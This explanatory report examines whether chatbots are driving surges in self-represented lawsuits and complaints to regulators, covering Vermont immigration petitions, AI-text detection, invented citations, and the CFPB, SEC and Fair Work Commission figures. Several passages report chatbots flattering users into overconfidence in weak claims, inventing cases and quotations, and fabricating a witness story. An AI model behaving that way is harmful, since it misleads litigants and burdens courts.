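Nearly all of the new cases were petitions against the director of U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services, the agency that decides applications for green cards and citizenship. Some applicants had waited two years or more for a decision. They asked the court for a writ of mandamus, an order that makes an official carry out a duty. The order would require the agency to decide the application, but not to approve it.

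Applicants from outside Vermont chose its federal court because it was small and fast and because the rules on where to sue a federal official are permissive. Starting in 2023, members of online immigration forums shared instructions for filing there and recommended AI tools for drafting. Shah and Levy reproduce the Reddit guide that recommends Microsoft Copilot and a $150 review by a freelance lawyer. The guide also lists the defendants to name, including the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security.

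It isn't clear how much of this surge AI caused. The Reddit guide dates from December 2024, after the peak year had ended, and Shah and Levy did not measure how many petitioners used a chatbot. An applicant could instead have copied an earlier petition and changed the names and dates. The instructions and the choice of court may have mattered as much as AI.

Immigration petitions of this kind belong to Shah and Levy's complex group because people without lawyers brought only about 6% of them before ChatGPT. The Vermont cases suggest that clear instructions can make such a case manageable for a layperson within a year or two. But *The New Pro Se* reports that the self-represented share of plaintiffs in immigration cases overall fell by 3.7 percentage points nationally.

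Vermont accounts for little of the national rise. Without it, the self-represented share in the database for fiscal 2024 would have been 16.6% instead of 17.1%. In fiscal 2025, 44 of the 50 states had more self-represented cases than in any year before ChatGPT's release.

### The Georgetown response

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that Shah and Levy blame AI for a rise that economic hardship and politics could explain. It is right that they have not proved that AI caused the rise. Everyone with an internet connection gained access to chatbots at the same time, so there is no group without access to compare. Shah and Levy acknowledge both points and argue only that the figures are difficult to explain without AI, although their conclusion is less careful and calls the increase "technology-driven."

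Financial hardship, rather than AI, could explain part of the growth, but the evidence is mixed. Georgetown Law points out that household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025 and that people who fall behind on debts get sued and can't afford lawyers. That would produce more defendants without lawyers, but their number fell. Hardship can also produce plaintiffs, such as a homeowner who sues to stop a foreclosure. In *The New Pro Se*, the share of self-represented plaintiffs whose court fee was waived, a rough sign of poverty, fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. The number of waivers still rose by roughly 30% because there were so many more plaintiffs.

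Georgetown Law also argues that Shah and Levy's simple and complex cases involve different kinds of people. Patent holders and investors tend to have money for lawyers, so hardship would increase self-representation mainly in the simple group, just as AI would. This is a good objection, and comparing the two groups can't rule it out. Social Security disability cases provide some evidence against it. They belong to the complex group, and few people who depend on disability benefits are rich, yet the self-represented share in Social Security cases fell by 2.3 percentage points.

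The Great Recession is a test of how much economic hardship can increase self-represented filings. Georgetown Law says that Shah and Levy's data show a 42% rise from 2008 to 2012. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts gave Law360 Pulse a much lower figure from official data, nearly 13% from 2007 to 2013. The recession does seem to have had some effect, since 37 of the 90 districts listed in Shah and Levy's appendix had their busiest pre-ChatGPT year between 2010 and 2013. But the count for fiscal 2025 is 79% above the long-run average, and it rose by 52% in two years.

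Cuts in federal enforcement may have contributed to the most recent growth. By October 2025, according to Georgetown Law, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dropped or rolled back 42 enforcement actions, and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had frozen new litigation. People who once relied on those agencies might now file their own lawsuits. But the self-represented share had already climbed from 11.4% to 14.5% by September 2024, before the administration that made these changes took office in January 2025. The cuts can't explain that earlier increase, and Shah and Levy did not test whether they explain any of the later one.

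In the database, the self-represented share fell from 14.1% in fiscal 2019, before the pandemic, to 12.5% by fiscal 2021, then returned to 14.1% in fiscal 2022. It rose clearly above the pre-pandemic level only in fiscal 2023, the year ChatGPT was released. The data therefore only partly support Georgetown Law's statement that the rise began in 2021, well before ChatGPT.

The doubts about the detector are partly justified. Georgetown Law notes that such programs perform worse on kinds of text their developers did not test, and that the benchmark Shah and Levy cite for Pangram did not include legal writing. But the 800 complaints from before 2023 are a test on legal writing, and Pangram flagged only one. Georgetown Law also cites research in which detectors disproportionately flagged non-native English speakers. The 800 complaints do less to address that concern, because lawyers wrote many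 of them. Paraphrasing can also hide AI text from a detector, so 18% may be too low.

The response also wrongly describes the 1,600 complaints in the test as filings by self-represented litigants. The sample included lawyers' complaints and leaned toward them. The error turns a finding about federal complaints in general into one about people without lawyers, and it makes detector bias against those people seem more important to the result than it could have been.

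Finally, Georgetown Law objects that Shah and Levy treat self-represented people as a burden even though their results have improved. Losses fell by six percentage points and settlements rose by three, but dismissals also rose by three, so the combined share of dismissals and losses fell only from 79% to 76%. Georgetown Law's point that lawyers also add to the courts' workload is stronger. Cases with lawyers have more docket entries than before, and about five in six non-prisoner cases are still not counted as self-represented.

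AI probably explains a good part of the rise, though no one has a credible estimate of how much. The growth came from plaintiffs in nearly every state, in the types of case where drafting matters most, while AI-written text was becoming common in complaints. Tashea told Law360 Pulse that no one has been able to say whether AI is driving lawsuits that would not otherwise have been filed.

### Filings in 2026

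Federal courts received 339,892 civil cases in the year to March 31, 2026, up 12% from 303,563 in fiscal 2025, according to U.S. Courts' *Judicial Caseload Profile*. This increase is poor evidence about self-representation because it includes a surge of habeas corpus petitions, which TRAC attributes to major campaigns by immigrant-rights lawyers to challenge their clients' detention.

U.S. Courts' *Table C-3* lists those petitions under prisoner cases, so they shouldn't affect the official non-prisoner counts. But Shah and Levy's appendix includes them among its 86 non-prisoner types. The 2,305 petitions in fiscal 2025 were too few to change the study's results much. Anyone extending the database series into 2026 would need to remove them.

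Chief Judge Bumb of New Jersey told Law360 that in the first 11 months of 2026, apparently the fiscal year, self-represented non-prisoner filings in her district were up more than 80% over 2024. They had already grown from 869 in fiscal 2024 to 1,225 in fiscal 2025. But other cases contribute more to her court's wider caseload problem. The district received 6,687 more non-prisoner cases in fiscal 2025 than in the year before, and only 356 of those were self-represented.

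In the District of Columbia, self-represented non-prisoner filings have doubled since 2019 and make up nearly a third of civil cases in 2026, but Chief Judge Boasberg hasn't noticed a significant increase on his own docket. The district's count rose by 400 between fiscal 2024 and 2025, from 957 to 1,357. If 20 judges shared the additional cases equally, each would receive 20 more a year, or fewer than two a month. A judge could easily miss that increase, especially if the new complaints were easier to read than the old ones, as Boasberg says they are.

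Appeals filed without a lawyer have also increased. Self-represented appeals in civil cases between private parties rose 28%, from 4,237 in fiscal 2024 to 5,430 in fiscal 2025, according to U.S. Courts' *Table B-19*. Self-represented appeals of all kinds rose 9%.

### Mostly many people filing once

The federal figures best fit the pattern of many people each filing once. In an unpublished preliminary analysis, Shah and Levy matched litigants' last names across cases. They found that people who had already sued without a lawyer were suing more often, but that this effect was small compared with the arrival of new litigants. Similarly, *The New Pro Se* reports that plaintiffs who had not appeared earlier in its sample filed 79.4% of the complaints that looked AI-written and 70.2% of the others. Some of these plaintiffs may have sued before in cases outside the sample.

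Repeat filing by the same person may also be growing more common, at least in state courts. California has added more than twice as many people to its list of vexatious litigants so far in 2026 as it did in 2022, according to Law360, and the number added in Texas has nearly tripled. Additions in Florida rose tenfold, partly because a new law broadened the definition. People are added to these lists only after a judge rules against them, so the lists may also be growing because judges are losing patience sooner.

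The Vermont petitions come closest to a coordinated campaign against one target. More than a thousand people in a year followed similar advice and sued the same agency in the same court. But they had no common organizer, and each wanted a decision on their own application.

The national data contain no evidence that anyone is using lawsuits to wear down a chosen target, but such a campaign would probably not be visible in the data. Filing 200 suits against one small company could ruin it, and those suits would make up less than 0.5% of the self-represented cases filed in fiscal 2025.

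## How many complaints are written with AI, and how they fare

Stanford University researchers found signs of AI-assisted drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints they examined from Santa Clara County, California, up from close to zero in 2022. Shah and Levy's detector flagged 18% of federal complaints from early 2026.

The two estimates come from different courts, but an estimate can depend even more on the method than on the court. *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, a summary from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reports that a detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same 2026 Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings.

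### Why detectors struggle with legal prose

An AI detector scores each document on habits that are more common in AI text than in human writing, such as frequent em dashes. Legal prose contains fewer of these clues because lawyers use a narrow vocabulary and repeat stock passages. A sentence such as "Plaintiff incorporates the preceding paragraphs by reference" could come from a lawyer, a layperson copying a sample or a chatbot. Companies that sell detectors may also have trained them on little or no legal writing.

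Detectors have similar trouble with other specialized prose. *SnapJudge* (2026) tested Pangram 4, a version of the program that Shah and Levy used, on mathematical proofs written by AI. It caught only 32.4% of them when given text extracted from PDF files. Many court papers are scans, and the software that converts scanned pages into text can add symbols that are common in AI writing, which makes human writing look more artificial. Avoiding false accusations then requires a stricter standard for flagging text, which lets more AI writing through.

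Detectors can also mistake human writing for AI output when people use them on kinds of text the developers did not have in mind. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) found that one publicly available detector flagged 81.4% of human-written passages in Kazakh. Kazakh is very different from legal English, so the error rate for legal complaints may differ.

The results also depend on what detector score counts as AI. For several detectors, *IdeaLens* (2026) runs each one on 80,000 human-written documents and sets the cutoff where it flags only 1% of them. Pangram 4 estimates how much of a text is AI-written and how much is AI-assisted, and *IdeaLens* counts a document as AI if the AI-written share plus half the AI-assisted share is at least 50%. A complaint that is 20% AI-written and 40% AI-assisted scores 40% and is counted as human-written, although a rule that counted any trace of AI would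 flag it. Choices like these make a range as wide as 10% to 98% less surprising.

### Estimating a share without judging any one complaint

A detector that makes many mistakes can still give a good estimate for a large group, provided that its error rates are known. The arithmetic is:

share flagged = (true AI share × detection rate) + (human share × false-alarm rate)

Solving for the true share gives:

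true AI share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose 300 of 1,000 complaints are AI-written, and a detector catches 80% of those but flags 5% of the human ones. It flags 240 AI complaints and 35 human ones, or 27.5% of the total. The formula gives (27.5% − 5%) ÷ (80% − 5%) = 30%, the true share.

But a judge who treated each flag as proof that AI wrote the complaint would wrongly accuse 35 people, about one in eight of those flagged. If only 20 of the 1,000 complaints were AI-written, the same detector would flag 16 of them along with 49 written by people, and three in four accusations would be false. The estimated share of AI-written complaints would still be correct, at 2%.

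An opinion column in the Argentine newspaper La Gaceta compares such an estimate to a poll, which can measure how a city voted but not how your neighbor did. The columnist also speculates that litigants will start delaying cases by accusing each other of using AI. Such an accusation would be much easier to make than to resolve.

The false-alarm rate for legal writing is fairly easy to measure, because if the detector flags a complaint written before ChatGPT's release, the flag is almost certainly a mistake. The detection rate is harder to measure because it requires filings known to be AI-written, and people seldom say that they used a chatbot.

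### Four county courts in California and Oklahoma

As examples of AI writing, Stanford researchers used nearly 1,000 filings that judges had criticized for citing nonexistent cases, according to Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026). A person can mistype a citation, but a brief full of plausible, nonexistent cases almost certainly came from a language model. The researchers combined these filings with comparison documents to make a benchmark called PhantomDocket, and they developed a method called ScoreMix to calibrate detectors' scores. They then estimated how many filings look more like the ones with invented citations than like filings from before ChatGPT.

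They applied this method to complaints from Santa Clara and San Francisco counties in California and from Tulsa and Oklahoma counties in Oklahoma. According to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*, they say this is the first attempt to measure AI use in state trial courts, which handle nearly all of the country's cases.

In 2026, 38% of Santa Clara complaints and 36% of San Francisco complaints, excluding debt collection, showed signs of AI, according to La Gaceta. The rates were highest in employment and commercial cases. In Santa Clara, the share rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026 for complaints filed by people without lawyers. It was 34% for complaints filed by lawyers there.

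These figures imply that lawyers filed most of the AI-assisted complaints. If AI was used in 72% of complaints from people without lawyers, 34% of those from lawyers and 38% overall, then people without lawyers filed only about one complaint in ten. Out of every 100 complaints, roughly 38 would be AI-assisted, 30 of them from lawyers and eight from people without lawyers. This split is approximate because the percentages are rounded, and it assumes that all three cover the same set of complaints. It suggests that signs of AI in a complaint are poor evidence that its author had no lawyer.

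The calibration has a weakness, because people who file invented citations are probably not typical users of AI. They didn't check their citations, so they may also have left more of the chatbot's wording in place. The method may miss chatbot drafts that a lawyer has rewritten, since these will be closer to ordinary legal prose. The researchers call their estimates conservative, which seems fair. Newer models may also write differently from those behind the older invented citations, and the researchers expect detection to get harder as models learn to imitate human style.

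The gap between Santa Clara's 38% and the federal 18% has several possible causes. The federal sample covers all types of civil case and stops in early 2026. Stanford HAI reports that Pangram and another detector, EditLens, either missed AI text in the filings with invented citations or needed extensive tuning to find it. If Pangram missed a similar amount in Shah and Levy's sample, their 18% is too low. State courts may also attract more AI use. Levy told Law360, in *Glut Of AI Filings Bogs Down Courts' Workload*, that the federal courts' fees and jurisdictional rules keep many people out, so his study probably understates how much litigants use AI.

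Disclosure rules may produce better data. From January 1, 2027, lawyers in California who use generative AI must tell the court (Benesch, *California’s New AI Law*, 2026). The duty does not extend to people without lawyers, so courts will learn less about them (the group with the 72% rate) than about lawyers (34%).

### Why debt-collection forms show almost no AI

The Stanford researchers found almost no AI text in debt-collection complaints, which make up about half of new cases in some courts. Creditors file these complaints on standard forms with boxes for the debtor's name, the amount owed and the date of the last payment, so they contain very little prose for a chatbot to write or a detector to examine.

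Excluding these cases makes a large difference to the headline figure. If half of a court's complaints are debt cases with no AI text and 38% of the rest show signs of AI, the rate for all complaints is 19%.

The absence of AI text also doesn't mean that people fill in these forms by hand. Georgetown Law refers to studies of state courts in which companies, particularly debt collectors, use AI for their filings. A program could select overdue accounts, fill in a form for each and submit thousands of them without composing a sentence. A text detector would miss these filings, just as it would miss hundreds of completed forms sent to a regulator by a harasser.

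### A simpler test for plaintiffs without lawyers

Or Cohen-Sasson, a researcher at the University of Miami School of Law, used no commercial AI detectors in *The New Pro Se*. He collected 12,842 complaints that people without lawyers filed in federal court from fiscal year 2018 to 2025. They came from civil rights cases and "other statutory" cases (a catch-all for claims under particular federal laws), the two categories in which self-representation had grown most.

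He measured three features of each complaint:

- how much its sentences vary in length, because AI text tends to be more even
- how often it uses words that are unusually common in AI text
- how varied its vocabulary is within a short moving window of text, because AI tends to repeat words less

Each complaint gets a rank between 0 and 1 on each of three features, with higher ranks for text that looks more like AI writing. He flags a complaint if its three ranks add up to more than 2.25, an average above 0.75.

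Some people naturally write this way, so the test also flags some complaints from before ChatGPT. Cohen-Sasson therefore subtracts the share flagged before ChatGPT's release from the share flagged afterwards. The difference is 13.9 percentage points for complaints written as free prose. It is only 4.3 points for complaints on the courts' fill-in forms, presumably because much of the text on those forms is preprinted.

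Subtracting the earlier rate also makes the estimate fairly insensitive to the cutoff. Lowering the cutoff from 2.25 to 2.00 gives an increase of 15.4 points, and raising it to 2.50 gives 10.3 points. A lower cutoff wrongly flags more human-written complaints in both periods, and most of those errors cancel out.

But AI-like style could have become more common for other reasons. Plaintiffs who filed after 2022 were less likely to have their fees waived, so they may have been better off and better educated, and may have written differently as a result. One of Cohen-Sasson's checks makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. If each of the three style features appeared strongly in a quarter of complaints, and the features were unrelated, all three would appear together in about 1.6% of complaints. They did so in 2.1% before ChatGPT and 8.3% afterwards. After adjusting for each feature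 becoming more common, the later figure is 2.6 times what chance would produce, up from 1.3 times.

He also found a close correlation between the share of flagged complaints and the number of ChatGPT users. This is weaker evidence, because almost any two things that grew steadily from 2023 to 2025 would be similarly correlated.

The estimate probably misses a lot of AI use. A plaintiff who asks a chatbot to explain the law, translate a paragraph or tidy up a draft may leave no trace in the three features. The estimate also averages over nearly three years, including the months just after ChatGPT's release, when few people were using it.

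That difference in timing helps explain why his results differ from the county study's. In the Ninth Circuit, which includes California's federal courts, his test flagged 14.9% of free-prose complaints, the lowest rate of any circuit. That is far below 72% but fairly close to the 19% that the Stanford researchers estimated for people without lawyers in Santa Clara in 2024.

### More citations and more dismissals

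The flagged complaints look more like a lawyer's work. They have a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 for unflagged complaints from the same period and 4.0 for complaints from before ChatGPT. Flagged complaints also came more often from people with no earlier complaint in the sample.

They did not do better in court. Among free-prose cases that had ended:

| | Flagged as AI-like | Not flagged |
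|---|---|---|
| Dismissed by the court | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Plaintiff won, among cases with a clear judgment for one side | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The dismissal figures leave out cases that the plaintiff dropped or the parties settled. The difference in win rates is too uncertain to support a conclusion, because only 47 flagged cases had a clear judgment. The flagged group's 6.4% win rate represents three wins, and a fourth would have put that group slightly ahead.

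Cohen-Sasson offers several explanations for the dismissals, though his data can't separate them. Chatbots write fluent prose with plenty of citations, but a federal complaint's survival depends mainly on specific, plausible facts, which only the plaintiff can supply. Easier drafting may also bring in weaker cases that nobody would have bothered to write up before. And chatbots tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy, so a plaintiff may become overconfident in a weak claim.

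Unfinished cases may account for part of the gap, a problem that Shah and Levy's 180-day window avoids. If dismissals come sooner than settlements, the recent cases that have already ended will include too many dismissals. Flagged complaints are newer on average because their share kept rising, so they would appear to fare worse even if they eventually did just as well. Cohen-Sasson acknowledges that unfinished cases could distort his results. Repeating his comparison with a fixed window would show how much of the gap is real.

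Even if the 7.5-point gap in dismissal rates between flagged and unflagged complaints is entirely real, it is consistent with the broadly stable outcomes that Shah and Levy found in federal records. They compared self-represented cases before and after ChatGPT, while Cohen-Sasson compared flagged and unflagged complaints within the later period. Flagged complaints made up 406 of the 2,317 finished free-prose cases, or 17.5%, so their higher dismissal rate would raise the overall rate by only 1.3 points. Shah and Levy found a rise of about three points, which could include an effect of this size.

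Both studies suggest that chatbots have made it easier to get into court but not noticeably easier to win. More plaintiffs may still be winning in total, because more cases at the same win rate mean more wins. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford policy fellow who did not work on the county study, told Focal News that using AI to draft a document "doesn't imply anything about quality."

### How often courts find invented citations

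Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a worldwide database of court decisions about material that AI made up. Bloomberg Government reported an early count of 712 decisions, about 90% of them from 2025. OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) reported that the total had passed 1,200 by April 2026, including about 800 from US courts. Charlotin told OPB that 10 cases had recently come in from 10 different courts on a single day. A California legislative committee later cited a researcher's catalog of 1,641 such decisions in its analysis of a bill on lawyers' use of AI that the state Assembly passed on August 31, 2026.

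People representing themselves filed more than 60% of the documents with such errors, according to an analysis of Charlotin's data by Laine AI, a company that sells legal drafting software. Straight Arrow's *Where does the most AI legal slop come from?* reports the analysis, which should be treated with some caution. The analysis ranks North Dakota first among the states with 109 cases and South Dakota second with 82, although they have very few lawyers, and it finds only 44 cases in all the federal courts. Laine AI's founder suggests that the size of the legal markets and the visibility of the cases explain the ranking. A simpler explanation is that someone may have misread "N.D." and "S.D.", which also stand for the Northern and Southern Districts of federal courts, as in "N.D. Cal."

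Other published figures don't match the database either. In *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge*, Saxena (2026) reports a law professor's statement that at least 1,000 incidents of lawyers filing fabricated citations are on record in federal courts. Charlotin's count in the same month was about 800, even though it covered all US courts and included filings by people without lawyers.

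The database records only cases in which a judge noticed invented citations and wrote about them, so the true number of invented citations must be higher. But the recorded cases are few compared with the likely amount of AI drafting. If 18% of the roughly 300,000 federal civil complaints filed each year contain AI text, that is about 54,000 complaints, not counting motions, briefs or state court filings.

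It is hard to tell from these counts whether newer models invent fewer citations, because the number of recorded cases also depends on how many people file AI-drafted documents and how often judges catch the inventions. Laine AI counted 25 cases in the first quarter of 2025, 249 in the last quarter and 237 in the first quarter of 2026. If AI use kept growing over that winter, as the Santa Clara figures suggest, a level count could mean that each document was less likely to contain an invented case. But the count for the newest quarter is often incomplete, and Charlotin told OPB in April that the rate was still rising. Judges also rule weeks or months after a filing, so some decisions from early 2026 concern documents written with 2025 models.

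Checking every citation in filings drafted with known models would be better, but none of these counts includes which model wrote a document. Newer models probably make fewer of these errors, since many chatbots can now look up a case before citing it. Errors can also be subtler than a fictitious case. According to Benesch, the California committee described a lawyer's brief, drafted with ChatGPT, in which 21 of the 23 quotations were made up.

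### Correct citations to irrelevant law

A court can usually identify an invented citation quickly. A clerk searches for the case in a legal database and finds either nothing or a different case under that number. Software can do much of this checking. The court can then disregard the citation and has a clear reason to penalize whoever filed it.

A real case that has nothing to do with the dispute takes more work to check. It appears in the database, so someone has to read it, work out what the court decided and compare its facts with those of the new lawsuit. The opposing lawyers have to do the same, because they can't assume that the judge will see the difference. If the judge rejects the argument, the ruling may have to explain why the case doesn't apply.

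A 5,000-word complaint would have about 30 citations at the median density for Cohen-Sasson's flagged complaints. A clerk who spends two minutes on each can confirm in an hour that all 30 exist. Reading them to check their relevance, at 15 minutes each, would take seven and a half hours. An unflagged complaint of the same length would have about 22 citations, which would take five and a half hours to check this way.

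Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor and co-author of the county study, told Focal News that he worries about AI that doesn't invent cases but "still craft[s] a kind of argument that really shouldn't be relied upon." Plaintiffs without lawyers may be unable to spot such an argument, and *From Process to Evidence* (2026) found no research on whether they can judge the quality of AI-written legal text.

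Better models could therefore invent fewer citations without reducing the work that a weak filing causes. They might even increase that work, since a court has one less reason to penalize a harasser whose citations are all real. But a judge can dismiss a complaint without reading any of the 30 cases if the deadline for suing has passed or the court has no jurisdiction.

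## Complaints and tips to regulators, ombudsmen and tribunals

Someone who finds a stranger's debt on their credit report can fill in a free web form at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for loans, credit cards and credit reports, instead of suing. The CFPB received more than 6.6 million complaints in 2025, about 22 times the number of civil lawsuits that reach federal district courts in a year.

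Ombudsmen, who investigate complaints against companies or public bodies, are also usually free to use. Tribunals, which work like simplified courts for one kind of dispute, usually charge little or nothing. Many of these bodies take complaints through web forms. How much work a complaint creates, and for whom, depends on the body.

### Who has to act on a complaint or tip

The company named in a CFPB complaint does most of the work of handling it. According to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026), the agency sent 90% of its 2025 complaints to companies, referred 3% to other regulators and found 7% not actionable. It forwarded nearly all of them within a day. In a statement on changes to its complaint system, the CFPB says that software forwards many complaints automatically and that staff review only some.

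A company has 15 days to answer a CFPB complaint in writing, or 60 if it first sends an interim explanation. The first person to read a complaint may work for the company it is about. The CFPB monitors whether answers are complete and on time, but it doesn't rule on who is right. Companies received about 5,984,100 complaints through the CFPB in 2025. If an employee spent ten minutes on each, that would take about a million hours, or a year's work for 500 people.

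Staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, assess a tip before anyone contacts the company it concerns. The company has nothing to respond to unless officials open an inquiry.

Australia's Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal, is closer to a court. A dismissed worker has 21 days to apply, the employer files a response, and a conciliator usually tries to get the two sides to settle. If the talks fail, a member of the Commission can decide an unfair dismissal claim. A claim that the employer had a prohibited reason for the dismissal, such as discrimination, is a "general protections" dispute. The Commission can try to resolve it but generally can't decide it, so the worker's next step is a court.

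An employer can rarely avoid this process or recover its costs. Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *AI-assisted Fair Work Commission Claims* (2026), a law firm's briefing for employers, notes that the Commission applies looser rules of evidence than a court and seldom orders the loser to pay the winner's costs. Neither side has a right to legal representation, so many workers probably apply without legal advice.

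### The CFPB's 6.6 million complaints

The CFPB's count has roughly doubled in each of the last two years:

| Year | Complaints received |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 352,400 |
| 2021 | 994,000 |
| 2023 | 1,657,600 |
| 2024 | 3,187,900 |
| 2025 | 6,635,400 |

Credit reporting accounts for 88% of the 2025 complaints and about 90% of the growth since 2019. The total nearly tripled between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT's release, so something other than chatbots must have started the rise. Growth then slowed until 2023 and sped up again as language models became popular.

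The CFPB says in its annual report that the increases "coincide with" language models and AI agents, which it claims allow bad actors to flood the system with repeated and spurious complaints. This argument rests on timing, which can't separate the effect of AI from that of anything else that spread in the same years. In its statement on the complaint system, the agency gives a longer list of causes, including credit repair firms, which charge people to clean up their credit reports, social media influencers who urge their followers to complain, AI tools that act on a person's behalf, and new businesses that dispute accurate information to raise credit scores. These causes overlap, since a credit repair firm can also use a chatbot.

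Differences between states suggest that AI is only part of the explanation. Georgia had the highest complaint rate, about one for every 21 residents, and Vermont had the lowest, about one for every 460. People in both states can use the same chatbots, so the gap probably has more to do with how many residents have damaged credit and how many credit repair firms are looking for customers in each state.

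Repeated disputes can get a debt removed from a credit report even when the debt is real. A credit bureau has 30 days to investigate a dispute, or 45 if the consumer adds new evidence, and must drop the negative item if it fails to act, according to American Banker's *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal citing abuse*. If a bureau missed its deadline for 2% of disputes, one dispute over an accurate debt would have a 2% chance of removing it, but 50 separate disputes would have a 64% chance. The legal deadline applies to disputes that consumers send directly to the credit bureaus. The CFPB says some credit repair firms use its complaint form to get around that process.

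### How many of the complaints are bogus

Companies can return a complaint to the CFPB without addressing its substance. In 2025 they returned about 469,800 because they suspected fraud, 63,200 because an unauthorized third party was involved and 302,200 as duplicates. Together these come to about 13% of everything companies received. (The CFPB leaves the duplicates out of its 6.6 million.)

The fraud figure depends heavily on one national credit bureau, which made more than 90% of the fraud returns. The other 4,000 or so companies, including its two main rivals, made fewer than 47,000 between them. The three bureaus hold files on many of the same people, so fraudsters seem to have little reason to nearly all pick the same one. That bureau probably applies the label more readily than the others. The CFPB acknowledges that companies have used the return categories differently.

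Returns could also understate the problem. Companies closed 53% of complaints with an explanation but no relief, and some of those complaints were probably attempts to erase real debts. A credit repair firm may go undetected as a third party if it submits complaints under its client's name.

But many complaints led to changes. The national credit bureaus closed 2.1 million complaints with "non-monetary relief" in 2025, up from 1.3 million in 2024. This usually means the bureau changed something on the person's report. That was a rise of about 62%, while the CFPB's total complaints rose by 108%, so the share of complaints that succeeded probably fell even though many more people got results. Some of the changes may have removed accurate debts that a bureau didn't verify in time, and companies have defined relief inconsistently. Even so, 2.1 million changes are difficult to reconcile with the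 CFPB's description of a system "overwhelmed by fictitious claims."

That description comes from WTOP's *Should you even bother making a complaint to the CFPB* (2026), which also reports that some consumer advocates and former CFPB employees say the agency appears to be discouraging complaints. The agency's latest staffing proposal would leave its complaint-handling team 40% smaller than at the start of 2025. An agency that wants to shrink has a reason to describe its workload as abuse, although the credit bureaus and the CFPB may still be right that there is a lot of abuse.

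AI also makes it harder to tell duplicates from honest complaints. According to Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026), the CFPB raised this problem in January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT's release. The credit bureaus were using software to reject batches of complaints that shared phrases and sentences, on the theory that they came from a template. Two strangers who describe the same problem to a chatbot may get nearly identical paragraphs, and the software could reject both. But a credit repair firm can ask a language model to word every complaint differently. Wording is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be of whether complaints share an author.

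### Two people and 14,000 tips

The SEC pays for useful tips. According to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), a person who volunteers original information can receive 10% to 30% of the sanctions if the information leads to a successful enforcement action with sanctions of more than $1 million. The smallest award is therefore about $100,000, provided that the SEC collects the money.

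A tip that costs $0.30 to generate and takes ten minutes to check and submit costs its sender about $3.63, counting time at $20 an hour. On money alone, even a one in 27,500 chance of the smallest award would make it worth sending. The obstacle is finding original information, because a chatbot has no inside information about companies. But the SEC's rules also accept original analysis of public information, and a language model could search thousands of company accounts for signs of fraud.

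The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal year 2025, up 8% from roughly 24,980 the year before, according to Phillips & Cohen, a law firm that represents whistleblowers. The SEC awarded only 48 people a little over $60 million in total in 2025.

Two people sent about 14,000 of the 2024 tips, according to Voronoi, a website that publishes data graphics. Voronoi is a weak source for this, but if the figure is right, everyone else sent about 11,000. We can then infer almost nothing about the public's behavior from the 8% rise, because a change in either person's habits could have caused it or hidden a change among everyone else.

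Even the subjects of the tips may reflect the interests of a couple of people. Outten & Golden, another law firm, notes that market manipulation fell from 37% of tips in 2024 to 28% in 2025. The drop could be due to a change in the markets or to one persistent filer sending fewer tips on the subject.

A person can file on this scale without a language model. If the two sent equal numbers, each submitted about 19 tips every day of the year, which a determined person could do by copying and pasting. In fiscal 2022, before ChatGPT existed, one person sent the Education Department's civil rights office more than 7,000 complaints of sex discrimination, over a third of all the complaints it received that year.

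A few people can distort an agency's totals much more easily than a court's. Filing 14,000 separate federal lawsuits would cost $5.67 million in fees, while sending 14,000 tips takes time but no money. At five minutes each, the two people's tips would take an SEC employee about 1,170 hours to read, more than half a year of full-time work. Some may still be worth reading, because a person who sends thousands of tips can occasionally be right.

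In these cases, one person files many times. The CFPB's complaints come mostly from many people with similar problems, although some of those people are clients of the same firms. Neither set of figures shows any sign of a campaign to wear down a chosen target.

### Australia's Fair Work Commission

The Fair Work Commission has gone further than either US agency in investigating AI's part in its workload. It received 44,039 applications in the ten months to the end of April 2026, almost exactly as many as in the whole previous financial year, according to its *General Manager statement* (2026). The monthly rate was therefore about 20% higher. The Commission expected its total workload to have grown by more than 70% in three years.

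Its president, Justice Adam Hatcher, believes that AI is the main cause. He called this "the only reasonable inference" in a February 2026 speech, iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings* reports. He first suspected AI when its characteristic language began appearing in applications. He then told ChatGPT that he had been dismissed and gave it a few basic facts. In under ten minutes he had an application and a witness statement containing "a substantially-invented story," Dynamic Business reports. The chatbot also suggested that he could expect $15,000 to $40,000 in compensation.

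In August 2026, Hatcher said that no developments in the labor market explained the growth, according to QLS Proctor's *FWC issues guidance note on AI use* (2026).

Changes in the law could also explain the increase, because reforms since 2022 have given the Fair Work Commission new kinds of dispute to handle. The law firm HFW's briefing *Is ChatGPT the new paid agent?* raises this possibility but cites Hatcher's reply that the increase came from the older types of claim. The Commission's *President’s statement* (2026) likewise singles out applications over unfair dismissal and general protections.

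The general manager is more cautious than Hatcher, and cites AI alongside a sharp rise in people representing themselves, tight budgets and limited resources. Some of the Commission's work is also unrelated to the number of applications. Because of a 2020 court ruling in a case involving the supermarket group Coles, it had to decide about 1,400 preliminary disputes over its jurisdiction between July 2023 and December 2025.

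### What the Commission's survey can tell us

The Commission also had research done on how applicants use AI. Hall & Wilcox's *Fair Work Commission responds to surge in AI-generated claims with new Guidance note* (2026) reports that about 40% of the applicants surveyed had used AI, and that 77% of those had used ChatGPT. *Drowning in dismissal claims* (Shannon and Rothfield, 2026) reports preliminary findings, given to a Senate committee, that 40% to 50% of applicants in unfair dismissal and general protections cases had used AI.

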